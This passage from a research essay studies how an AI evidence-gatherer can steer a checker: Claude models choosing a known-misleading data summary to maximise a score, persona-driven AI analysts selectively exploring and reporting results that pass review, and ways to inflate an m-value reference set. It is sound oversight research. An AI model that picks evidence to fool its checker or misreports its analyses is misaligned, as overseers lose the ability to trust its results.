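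The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost triple the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine found no significant relationship. The 29 analyses used 21 different combinations of control variables. None of the factors examined, which were the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of each analysis's quality, readily explained the differences in their estimates. An interested party choosing among the 29 reports could therefore use competent work to support either "no clear bias" or "a very large bias", and a reviewer who looked only for poor quality would probably not notice the selection.

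Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the project and concluded that the results diverged mainly because the research question was unclear and teams interpreted it differently. If so, science is more credible than the spread of results suggests, but a gatherer who is free to interpret the question can still influence the result just as much. A checker can remove some of that freedom by defining exactly what the gatherer must estimate.

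A larger study of this kind found even more variation. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received survey data from 31 countries, with six questions about policies such as pensions and health care. They had to submit their analysis plans before running them, and every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result, so nobody needed a striking finding.

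The teams reported 1,253 statistical models. A little over half showed no significant effect, about a quarter showed a significant negative effect and 17% a significant positive one. The teams gave 89 verdicts in all, because some judged two measures of immigration separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 verdicts, supported it in 23 and concluded in 12 that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues identified 107 decisions that at least three teams shared, but these and the researchers' characteristics left 95% of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

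Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses rather than one, since immigration may affect support for pensions and support for housing differently. Much of the variation was between models from the same team, and most estimates lay in a narrow range around zero. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a loosely stated hypothesis and data that seem suitable. The request to "show that the payroll program works" is at least as loosely stated.

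#### Did the estimates follow the analysts' views?

Before the analysis began, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between these views and the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the same data and reported a significant link. They classed 31 of the 71 teams with numerical results as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates.

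The two groups' average estimates differed by only 0.033 on a standardised scale in the raw data, but by 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines. Five design choices, such as whether to measure immigration as a total or as a yearly flow and whether to include every country, accounted for 68% of the adjusted gap. Borjas and Breznau argue that the earlier analysis missed the link because it held such choices constant. If people's views affect their results through the models they choose, comparing only people who chose the same model hides the effect.

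They do not know whether the researchers deliberately favored congenial models. One innocent explanation they offer is that people stop looking once they find a result that makes an appealing story. This is a form of optional stopping in which people stop running new analyses rather than stop collecting data.

The finding is in dispute. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl report that the way Borjas and Breznau coded some variables effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted their hypothesis. With those estimates restored, the link is no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's result that only three of 84 alternative models showed a significant link, all of them close to the original specification.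 Borjas and Breznau had run 883 models and found a link in 88% of them, using a looser significance threshold of 10%. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Breznau and Borjas say that nothing in the comment warrants a correction, and another version of the reply disputes that there was a coding error. The two pairs of experts worked from the same estimates but reached opposite conclusions about whether researchers' choices reflect their views.

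The data probably cannot settle the question, because only nine teams were anti-immigration and the teams' views were not randomly assigned. There is much stronger evidence that results vary between analysts. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original within a set tolerance.

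When different analyses give different results, a hostile gatherer can run the alternatives and deliberately pick one, without any unconscious drift towards a preferred answer. Human teams needed months to produce the range of results in the immigration study. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents try 100 models per run on the same data, and each run cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes.

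### Trials stopped on good news

The best human evidence on stopping data collection early comes from medicine, where doctors sometimes end a trial early because a treatment appears to work. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but did not stop early. On average, the relative risk (the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. So if the other trials of a treatment found no benefit, a typical trial stopped early would suggest that the treatment prevented 29% of bad outcomes.

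The exaggeration was greatest in trials with few bad outcomes, and it appeared whether or not the trial had a formal stopping rule. A trial with a formal rule can keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% and still overestimate the effect, because it stops when chance happens to add to the real effect. A payroll agent that stops testing as soon as passes outnumber failures is an extreme case. If the program passes 75% of tests, the agent has a 75% chance of stopping after one test and reporting a 100% pass rate.

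Bassler and colleagues' comparison is observational, because nobody chose at random which trials would stop early. It also somewhat overstates the bias, because trials with lucky early results tend to stop early, leaving too few of them in the other group. Averaging all the trials would give a fairer estimate, but that requires the unsuccessful ones to be public. An AI gatherer should produce bias in the same direction, but the bias could be larger, since an agent can look after every result and medical committees look at a trial only a few times.

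### What changed when the rules changed

Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors disclose their choices by stating their stopping rule, listing every variable and condition, and reporting results with and without any exclusions or control variables. The proposal assumes that most researchers are honest, and Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that it would not help against wilful deception. They rejected publishing raw data as the main remedy because reviewers don't have time to reanalyse every study. An automatic checker may well have the time, so this remedy could work better for AI than for people.

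Other reforms require researchers to commit themselves before they see results. Since 2000, researchers have been able to register a trial and its main outcome on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials that a US government institute funded. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later.

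A drop from 57% to 8% would be expected if researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the data. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed over the same decades. For example, ordinary care for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other possible explanations, the use of placebos and industry sponsorship, and neither accounted for the drop.

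For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the study's plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared psychology papers in this format with standard ones. Their main finding, as cited by Patra and Jha, was that the first hypothesis in the paper received support in 96% of standard articles and 44% of Registered Reports. The format may not explain the whole gap, because researchers choose it themselves and may use it more often for doubtful hypotheses or for repeating studies they distrust.

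Whatever its true size, the effect combines two changes, and a checker of AI work can make only one of them. A Registered Report fixes the analysis in advance, which a payroll company can also require of its agent. It also removes the author's reason to want a positive result, because the journal will publish the paper whatever the result. The company cannot promise to release the program whatever the result, so its agent would still have the same reason to look for gaps in the plan.

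*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur et al., 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics for a suspicious excess of results that only just reached significance. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to this excess, but studies that had also filed a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the intended analysis in detail, showed less of it. Researchers chose whether to write these plans, and careful people may be more likely to do so, so the plans themselves may not explain the difference. The result does fit the logic of forking paths, though, since a registration that names only a study and its outcome leaves most analysis choices open.

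Even detailed plans often leave some choices open. *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (Kahan, Forbes and Cro, 2019) cites two reviews of clinical trial protocols. Between 11% and 20% of protocols did not specify the statistical model for the main outcome. Another 42% specified the model but omitted essential details, and 19% allowed the investigators to choose the final model after seeing the data. One protocol it discusses would keep certain variables if they were "significant or quasi-significant", without defining "quasi-significant".

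They count a plan as complete if the investigators can write the analysis code in advance and try it on simulated data. Any later choice must follow a rule that would lead two people to exactly the same decision, such as using a particular method if more than 5% of outcomes are missing. This test suits AI agents well, since they can write the code with almost no effort. But the timing needs more care than it does with people. A human team would struggle to explore a dataset thoroughly and then write a plan that hides having done so, whereas an agent with early access could run thousands of analyses in an afternoon and register the one that worked. The company therefore has to withhold the data until the agent has submitted its plan.

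Rules also have to be enforced. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, counted 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of them (41%) on time and for 2,686 (64%) in total.

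These are direct counts, so they avoid the doubts about before-and-after comparisons, but they do not show why sponsors failed to report. Some may have been hiding bad news, and others may have been short of staff or disorganised. A sponsor with something to hide can go unnoticed among those that miss the deadline for ordinary reasons, as with the crashing tests in Dye's example. A company that runs its agent's tests through its own logging system does not rely on the agent to report them, so a missing result there would be a clear warning.

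## An experiment with a fixed verifier and chosen evidence

Human analysts vary many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much any single choice changed their results. Oikonomou and Raonic fixed the data, the possible answers, the checker and its thresholds, so the gatherer could choose only which of 12 permitted summaries of the data the checker would read. With one of those summaries, the checker was wrong in all 1,500 cases where the possible answers included the right one.

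### Recovering an equation from data

The checker's task is to find the equation behind a simulation. Picture dye in a narrow channel, and let u be its concentration at each place and time. If the dye drifts with the current and spreads out as it goes, u follows an advection–diffusion equation:

rate of change of u = a × (slope of u) + b × (curvature of u)

The slope and curvature are taken along the channel, and a and b are fixed numbers. The checker receives slightly noisy simulated values of u and must work out which terms belong on the right-hand side. The eight candidate terms are a constant, u, u², u³, the first three derivatives of u along the channel, and u times its slope. The checker tries all 92 combinations of one, two or three terms.

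AI systems already help choose which evidence to gather. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), a language model helps propose equations, which guide what data the system collects next.

Rates of change are hard to calculate from noisy data, because small errors in two neighbouring values can produce a large error in the difference between them. The checker avoids the problem with a method that Messenger and Bortz (2020), in *Weak SINDy For Partial Differential Equations*, developed for equations in space and time. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a smooth function φ, known as a test function, and integrates. If φ is zero at the start and end of the observation period, then

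∫ (rate of change of u) × φ dt = −∫ u × (rate of change of φ) dt.

The right-hand side needs only u itself and the rate of change of φ, which has an exact formula. Each test function therefore reduces the equation to two numbers that should match. (A test function is a mathematical weight, not a test of the kind that the payroll agent runs.)

A summary is the set of these numbers, computed from 7, 13 or 25 moments in the simulation and with two, three, four or five test functions in time, which gives 12 options. The checker fits each combination of terms to about half of the numbers and uses the other half to measure the residual, which is the size of the misfit relative to the numbers the equation should reproduce. A residual of 0 is a perfect fit, and a residual of 1 is no better than predicting zero everywhere. The checker then gives one of three verdicts.

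- "Identified", if the best combination has a residual of at most 0.05, beats its rivals by a set margin and passes two further checks. The checker names the equation.
- "Outside the library", if even the best combination has a residual of at least 0.20. The true equation then seems to contain a term that the library lacks.
- "Inconclusive" in all other cases.

The simulations used six equations, five of which are in the library. The sixth, hyperdiffusion, needs a fourth derivative that the library does not contain, so the correct verdict for it is "outside the library".

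### Seven samples against 25

In Oikonomou and Raonic's worked example, the true equation is advection–diffusion. With 25 samples and two test functions, the checker finds exactly the right two terms, with a residual of 0.006. With seven samples and five test functions from the same simulation, the residual is 0.953, and the checker classifies the equation as outside the library.

This happens because a computer cannot use every moment of a continuous record, so it approximates an integral by adding up weighted values at the moments it has. The test functions are sine waves. The first completes half an oscillation during the observation period, and the fifth completes two and a half. Seven samples are enough to represent the first but not the fifth.

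A simpler example shows roughly how large the error is. Suppose u rises steadily from 0 to 1, so its rate of change is always 1, and we apply the checker's sine waves and integration rule (Simpson's rule). Dividing the number computed from u by the number computed from a rate of 1 should then give 1.

| Samples | Test function | Computed from u | Computed from a rate of 1 | Implied rate of change |
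|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | First | 0.636 | 0.637 | 1.0 |
| 7 | Fifth | −0.852 | 0.252 | −3.4 |
| 25 | Fifth | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.0 |

With seven samples, the first test function implies that u is rising at a rate of 1, and the fifth implies that it is falling at a rate of 3.4. No constant rate fits both, so a checker that treats these numbers as accurate will wrongly conclude that the rate is not constant. In the full experiment, the same kind of error makes all 92 combinations fit badly, including the true one. The checker has no output for inaccurate integrals, so it reports missing physics instead.

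This error would remain even if the measurements had no noise, and specialists know about it. *Fourier Weak SINDy* (2026) calls the form of the test functions a key design choice that significantly affects performance. In *Weak Form Scientific Machine Learning*, Tran and Bortz (2025) use functions that fade smoothly to zero at both ends, and choose their width by estimating the integration error from the data, without knowing the true equation. A careful engineer would therefore avoid the summary with seven samples and five test functions, but in this experiment the gatherer chooses the summary.

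Oikonomou and Raonic first measured the checker's errors with nobody choosing. Among 600 simulations whose equation was in the library, five test functions and seven samples led the checker to reject the library wrongly in all 600. With 13 samples it did so in 27, with 25 samples in 13, and with 49 samples in 10. A second set of 1,500 such cases covered the full menu and gave these numbers of wrong rejections:

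| Samples | 2 test functions | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 138 | 356 | 1,500 |
| 13 | 0 | 8 | 31 | 72 |
| 25 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 41 |

With the same simulations, the same checker can be never wrong or always wrong, depending on the summary. The limit on steering under public testing assumed a checker that has the correct probability of each result. This checker does not meet that assumption, because it does not account for the fact that a seven-sample summary can produce a large residual for a true equation.

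The checker also cannot detect this from the summary it was given. When one seven-sample rejection is right and another is wrong, comparing their residuals identifies the right one only 59% of the time, little better than chance. With a fine summary, by contrast, the residual perfectly separates in-library equations from hyperdiffusion. The checker calculates its residual and other diagnostics from the numbers in the summary, so it cannot use them to determine how far those numbers are from the true integrals. Oikonomou and Raonic leave open whether a computable bound on this error could provide the missing information.

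### A score that rewards rejection

Next, they gave the gatherer a reason to choose which evidence to gather. Each summary's public score is 10 points for a definite verdict, plus a margin for how clearly the verdict passed its threshold, minus a tiny penalty for extra samples.

- For "identified", the margin is the smallest of three quantities, one of which is 1 − residual/0.05. It can never exceed 1.
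- For "outside the library", the margin is residual/0.20 − 1, with a cap of 4.

In the worked case, the wrong rejection has a margin of 0.953/0.20 − 1 = 3.77 and scores 13.77, while the correct identification scores 10.87. Even a perfect fit can't give an identification more than 11, but a rejection scores more than 11 whenever the residual exceeds 0.40. Because a large misfit counts as strong evidence of missing physics, an integration error large enough to ruin the fit also gets the highest score.

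The main experiment had 1,800 cases, covering 50 randomly generated versions of each of six equations under six noise conditions. Always admitting the summary with the highest score made the checker reject the library in every case, the same result as a program that ignored the data and always printed "outside the library". This verdict was correct for the 300 hyperdiffusion cases and wrong for the other 1,500.

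### Agreement among four summaries

The proposed safeguard stops the gatherer from choosing a single summary. For each number of samples, the checker compares the verdicts from two, three, four and five test functions. It gives a definite verdict only if, for at least one number of samples, all four verdicts are definite and agree. If more than one group of four qualifies, it uses the group whose lowest score is highest. In the worked case, the four summaries with seven samples disagree, but all four with 25 samples identify advection–diffusion, so the rule gives the right answer.

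For comparison, Oikonomou and Raonic also tried a fixed rule that always uses 25 samples and five test functions.

| Benchmark | How the summary is chosen | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1,800 cases) | Highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 |
| | Agreement of four | 1,435 | 3 | 362 |
| | Fixed fine summary | 1,442 | 41 | 317 |
| Second (900 cases) | Highest score | 828 | 72 | 0 |
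| | Agreement of four | 645 | 0 | 255 |
| | Fixed fine summary | 900 | 0 | 0 |

On the first benchmark, requiring agreement removes 38 wrong verdicts compared with the fixed fine summary and loses only seven right ones. Coverage falls slightly, from 82% to 80%. But most of the improvement over choosing by score comes from using a fixed summary, which alone removes 1,459 of the 1,500 errors.

Requiring agreement prevented wrong verdicts better than making the summary finer. In another 1,800 cases, a single summary with 49 samples and five test functions still gave 29 wrong verdicts. A rule that required agreement and allowed up to 49 samples gave none, with 1,509 right verdicts and 291 cases undecided.

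Agreement fails when all four summaries share an error. In the three wrong verdicts that survived on the first benchmark, all four seven-sample summaries rejected advection–diffusion, as did the 49-sample reference summary. Oikonomou and Raonic searched every group of four for other cases of agreement on a wrong answer and found none. So even a gatherer that knew the truth and could pick the group could have caused no more than three errors. This is encouraging, but the search covered only 12 prescribed options, and an agent that could design its own summaries might find four that agree on something false.

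The four summaries also overlap, because the set of five test functions includes the set of two. A related rule compared two sets of test functions and required more samples if they disagreed. Making the two sets completely separate, to get independent evidence, had no measurable benefit. The rule made no errors in 720 cases either way, but its right answers fell from 605 to 489.

The main results hold for noise of at most 0.5%, and errors increase with more noise. In sets of 240 new cases, the agreement rule gave 18 wrong verdicts at 1% noise, 155 at 5% and 169 at 10%. At 5% and 10%, the reference was wrong in about two cases out of three, so the summaries agreed on the checker's mistakes.

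A planned test on two-dimensional problems went wrong in the same way. The checker was right only 57% of the time on noiseless cases, even with a high-resolution summary that the gatherer could not choose. Oikonomou and Raonic therefore count this as a failure of the checker rather than a fair trial of the safeguard. The result is still a useful warning, because among 11,000 cases whose equation was in the library, agreement gave 6,761 wrong verdicts, 4,239 undecided ones and no right ones.

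### When the harmful summary fits better

The second benchmark uses PDEBench, a public collection of simulated physics problems. It was the only one of four further tests, all planned in advance, in which the checker was reliable enough to proceed. The data describe two substances that react with each other and spread across a surface. The gatherer has the same menu as before, but the checker has different candidate terms and thresholds.

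Here the score mostly caused the opposite error, false identification. In 69 of its 72 wrong verdicts, the checker accepted an equation with the diffusion term missing. These errors came from 23 of the 60 simulations, and each of those 23 failed at all three noise levels, so there were only 23 independent failures. All of them used 25 samples and two test functions, the same option that gave the right answer in the worked case and made no wrong rejections in 1,500 cases on the first benchmark. A company that vetted its menu on the first benchmark would therefore have had good reason to keep this option.

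The wrong equation also had a lower median residual, 0.0033 against 0.0086 for the correct equation under the fixed fine summary, and it passed every check. The saved records do not show why the checker dropped diffusion, or whether the true equation would have passed on the same summary. *From Data to Theory* (2026), in which AI agents fitted laws of materials science, reports a similar problem. Incomplete or incorrect formulas could fit almost as well as the correct form of the Kuhn equation, a specialised law.

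This benchmark matters more than the first for anyone worried about false acceptance. On the first, the gatherer could easily obtain a wrong rejection but almost never a wrong identification. Oikonomou and Raonic mention only four individual summaries that produced a wrong identification, and agreement would have blocked all four. A payroll agent that wants its program released needs the equivalent of a wrong identification, and simply picking the highest score produced 69 wrong identifications on the second benchmark.

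The fixed fine summary made no mistakes on the second benchmark and left nothing undecided. Agreement also made no mistakes, but it left 255 cases undecided, including all 180 in one group where the library lacked one substance's diffusion term. By a rough measure, it also used nearly four times as much computation. The fixed summary did better here, but agreement made fewer errors on the first benchmark, so neither rule is better in general.

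### What the Claude models chose

So far a simple rule has picked the highest score. Oikonomou and Raonic also gave the choice to three of Anthropic's models. Each saw a table of all 12 summaries with their verdicts, residuals and scores, and had to choose one in a single reply. The table did not say which verdicts were true. The instructions set one of four goals: be accurate, be decisive, maximise the score, or report missing physics. These are the wrong verdicts in 180 cases whose equation was in the library:

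| Model | Be accurate | Be decisive | Maximise the score | Report missing physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 13 | 174 | 179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 144 | 180 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 14 | 102 | 180 |

The last column is the least surprising, because asking the models to report missing physics is close to asking for a rejection, and the menu offered a wrong rejection in every case. (The one case missing from Opus's total was a request that timed out.) The score column is more informative because those instructions never mentioned missing physics, yet the score still led the models to choose the summary that gave the wrong verdict. Asking them to be decisive did much less harm, so a preference for definite answers does not by itself explain the errors.

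Haiku's count under the score goal may have been lower because it was worse at following the goal, not because it was more careful. In an earlier trial with 24 cases, Oikonomou and Raonic told models to follow the score exactly. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, picked the top-scoring summary in at most three cases and got 22 verdicts right. Claude Opus 4.6 picked it in all 20 of its valid replies, and 16 of the verdicts were wrong. The small model got better results by following its instructions less well, perhaps because it preferred fine summaries or was just bad at comparing numbers.

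The position of the harmful summary in the table does not explain the models' choices. When the researchers shuffled the rows for 72 of the cases under the score goal, the three models still chose that summary in 195 of 216 replies.

In separate prompts, the models had to name the least trustworthy of the 12 summaries. Opus named the one with seven samples and five test functions in 188 of 216 cases, Haiku in 163 and Sonnet in 158. In those 188 cases, Opus had chosen this summary twice when the goal was accuracy and 175 times when the goal was to report missing physics. Haiku had chosen it 19 and 156 times in its 163 cases, and Sonnet 9 and 154 times in its 158.

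The experiment does not establish that the models were being deceptive by submitting evidence they knew to be bad. The trust question came in a separate call, so a model may not have made the same judgement when it chose what to submit. Oikonomou and Raonic make no claim about beliefs or intent. The models also had to name some summary as the worst, whether or not its verdict was wrong. Opus distrusted this summary in at least eight of the 36 hyperdiffusion cases, where its verdict was correct. The answers do show that the models could usually identify the weakest evidence, and that a different goal was enough to make them submit it.

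In one small test, Qwen chose a summary, saw the verdict, and then decided whether to accept it, ask for a second summary or give no answer. Over 1,296 decisions, this produced 750 right verdicts and 11 wrong ones. A fixed rule that always checked Qwen's first choice against a second summary did better, with 1,056 right verdicts and none wrong.

All the models in the main trial came from one company, and stronger ones have replaced them. Some newer models took a related test, though without a score that favoured a particular verdict. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) asked AI agents to measure how a material conducts and stores heat, using a simulator that might be too coarse or might lack some real physics. For each quantity, the agent gave a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. When the only fault was a coarse simulator, the ranges of GPT-6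 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models contained the true value every time, while those of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Newer models can therefore deal with this kind of numerical error when their goal is the right answer. The same skill would help a model whose goal is a wrong answer to find the summary that produces it.

### Was the score to blame?

The obvious objection is that the fault lies with whoever designed the score. It rewards a terrible fit more than a perfect one, so anyone who maximises it will get bad science.

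This is largely true. After seeing the results, Oikonomou and Raonic varied the score's two scale constants over four orders of magnitude, testing 289 combinations. With the original constants, choosing the highest score was wrong in all 180 in-library cases in their set. With the best constants, it was wrong in 13 and still recognised all 36 cases of hyperdiffusion. The 1,500 errors are therefore stronger evidence about one formula than about AI gatherers in general.

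But they found the better constants by comparing verdicts with the known truth. A company could tune a score on past cases this way, but it would have to rely on new cases resembling them. Even the best constants left an error rate of 7%. The fixed fine summary, which needs no score, was wrong in under 3% of in-library cases on the first benchmark.

Weston and colleagues use a score that does not have this flaw. The score is the width of the agent's range plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses the true value, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores are better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, a vague range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a confident but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. An agent does best by reporting what it believes. However, the score works only if someone knows the true value. A checker trying to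 find out whether a claim is true can score only what it sees, and the summary does not show the numerical error.

The objection also does not cover the errors on the second benchmark, because correcting the score's bias towards rejection would not have prevented them. For the false identifications there, the score depended almost entirely on the residual, and a smaller residual earned more points. Preferring the best-fitting evidence led to 69 wrong equations, even though it sounds like reasonable scientific practice.

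A hostile gatherer does not need a score to steer the checker. The summary with seven samples and five test functions produced a rejection in all 1,800 cases of the first benchmark, whether or not rejection was correct, so a gatherer that wanted a rejection could have got one every time. A better score can keep a well-meaning agent from choosing that summary, but to stop an agent with its own aims, the owner would have to remove the option, which requires knowing beforehand that the checker misreads it.

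## Experiments with AI models as data analysts

The models in Oikonomou and Raonic's experiment chose from 12 prepared summaries. An AI agent that analyses a dataset decides for itself what to measure, which cases to include and which statistical model to fit. It usually reports a conclusion as well as a number, and either can be biased. If the agent looks for or reports estimates that favour one side, the analysis is biased and the number changes. Bias in the verdict changes what the agent concludes from the same numbers. A separate checker removes only bias in the verdict, so how much it helps depends on which bias AI agents are prone to.

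### Opposed beliefs and the same data

Miao and colleagues gave AI agents a belief and recorded how it affected their work. They used four questions on which published research disagrees: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influences body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposed personas, short descriptions of who the agent was supposed to be. One immigration persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other wanted the laws relaxed and thought the evidence pointed the other way. Every persona ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result.

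The agents were copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each worked in ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten specifications (complete sets of choices about data and method), read the results and planned the next ten. After the last round it chose one of its 100 specifications as its finding. Twenty agents worked on each question under each persona, producing 160 reports in total. A separate AI reviewer rejected 23 of them for serious errors, and the comparisons between personas cover the other 137.

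On immigration, the average estimates of the two personas differed by 0.020, or two percentage points of support for welfare programmes for each one-point rise in immigrants' percentage share of the population. The corresponding gap among 42 human teams in the immigration study was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The personas' estimates also differed in the expected direction on the other three questions.

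There are three reasons to doubt the 72% figure. Auspurg and Brüderl dispute whether the human teams' views affected their results at all. Miao and colleagues also sorted the teams by whether they expected the hypothesis to be true, while Borjas and Breznau had sorted them by whether they wanted tougher immigration laws. These can differ, since a researcher can favour immigration and still expect it to erode support for welfare. Finally, when measured in z (the estimate divided by its standard error), the gap between the agents is 5.7, about nine times the gap of 0.6 between the human teams.

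The gap between the personas does not depend on the human figures, and it remained after several changes to the experiment. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The personas still differed by 0.008, two-fifths of the original gap. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, produced a similar gap. Vague questions explain part of the disagreement among human teams, but a similar gap also appeared when all the agents had to estimate the same thing, the effect of the immigrant share on a combined score of welfare support.

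### Exploring, then choosing

The agents' logs recorded every specification, including the 99 that each agent did not report, so Miao and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. In the first round, agents with opposed personas got almost identical results. The gap then widened steadily, and by the tenth round the average specification leaned towards the agent's assigned belief. The specification that each agent reported leaned further in that direction. Exploration and final selection both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

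The agents' notes suggest how their exploration became biased. Two agents with opposed personas ran nearly the same simple regression and got nearly the same small negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent took it as a sign that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and planned to control for them in the next round. A competent statistician could defend either response, but an agent that checks for confounding only when it dislikes a result will have mostly results it likes after ten rounds.

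The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Specifications tended to give negative estimates when they used the stock of immigrants living in a country and positive estimates when they used the yearly flow. The odds that a pro-immigration agent used a flow measure were 2.2 times those for an anti-immigration agent. The two personas' average reported z values were 5.7 apart, while the central 95% of z values across all acceptable specifications spanned 8.2, from −5.3 to 2.9, so the agents did not simply choose the most extreme results.

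### What the reviewers could see

The AI reviewer was Codex, which comes from a different company than the agents that wrote the main reports. It received the research question, a description of the data and a summary of the chosen specification (the outcome, sample, control variables, model and method for calculating standard errors). It had to say whether any error was serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. Three people with PhD-level training in statistics answered the same question for 40 of the reports, without knowing that an AI had produced the analysis or which persona it had used. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40, or 78%.

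These reviewers were in the same position as a checker under hidden testing, because each saw one specification and the agent did not show them the other 99. The summary contained nothing false, and the chosen specification was usually sound on its own, so checking for errors could not reveal that the agent had picked it for its result. Reports from opposed personas passed at similar rates on every question, so a reader with two contradictory reports would have learned nothing from both having passed.

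The reviews were also rather noisy. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, while two reviewers who each passed three-quarters of the reports at random would agree on about 25. The human reviewers agreed with one another even less, by the measure that Miao and colleagues used. The pass rates therefore show that reviewers seldom found a decisive objection, but not that the analyses were right.

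### Comparing a result with the analyses nobody reported

Miao and colleagues propose judging a finding by its position among all the analyses that someone might reasonably have reported. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how unusual the result would be in new data. Their m-value, short for multiverse value, holds the data fixed and asks how unusual the result would be under a different analysis. Let t be the reported result and T the result of an analysis drawn at random from a set of acceptable ones. Then

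m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t).

One human team, for example, reported an estimate with a z of −12.2. About 1.5% of the acceptable analyses gave a z that low or lower, so m is 0.03. If people reported analyses drawn at random from the acceptable set, 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05. A much larger share suggests that the reported results came from the extremes of the set.

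A procedure called Agentic Bootstrap builds the set. A language model writes personas with opposed beliefs and a neutral one. Copies of an agent then analyse the data under each persona, and the procedure logs every specification and keeps those that pass review. For the immigration question, 4,392 of more than 6,000 specifications passed, at a cost of about $100, and 71% of those that passed gave a negative estimate. The central 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents did.

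Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that the human teams had reported, and 13.5% fell below 0.05. Among statistically significant specifications, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but the difference may also arise because people work differently from agents. About a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried, and the human teams had been promised co-authorship whatever they found.

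An m-value depends entirely on the set of analyses used to compute it. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with Codex, it agreed with the original on 93% of the decisions about which human reports had m-values below 0.05. This suggests that the choice of agent has little effect on those decisions, but it doesn't show the same for the choice of personas, instructions and review standard, which also shape the set.

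An untrusted gatherer could exploit this dependence if it supplied the set. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the one the gatherer reports, so that m is 0.04. The gatherer then adds 200 variations on its preferred method, 60 of which also reach that level. Now 80 out of 1,200 do, and m rises to 0.13. Each added analysis might pass review. The checker therefore has to build the set, or at least settle the instructions for building it before seeing the reported result.

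### Verdicts that move without the estimates

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration surveys and found almost the opposite pattern. They tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent had to finish a plan of up to 750 words before analysing the data. It then reported the estimates from all its specifications and gave one of three verdicts on the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy: support, lack of support, or not testable.

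Each agent did this 20 times under each of three prompts. The first was neutral. The second told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| "Support" verdicts, neutral prompt | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
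| "Support" verdicts, stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
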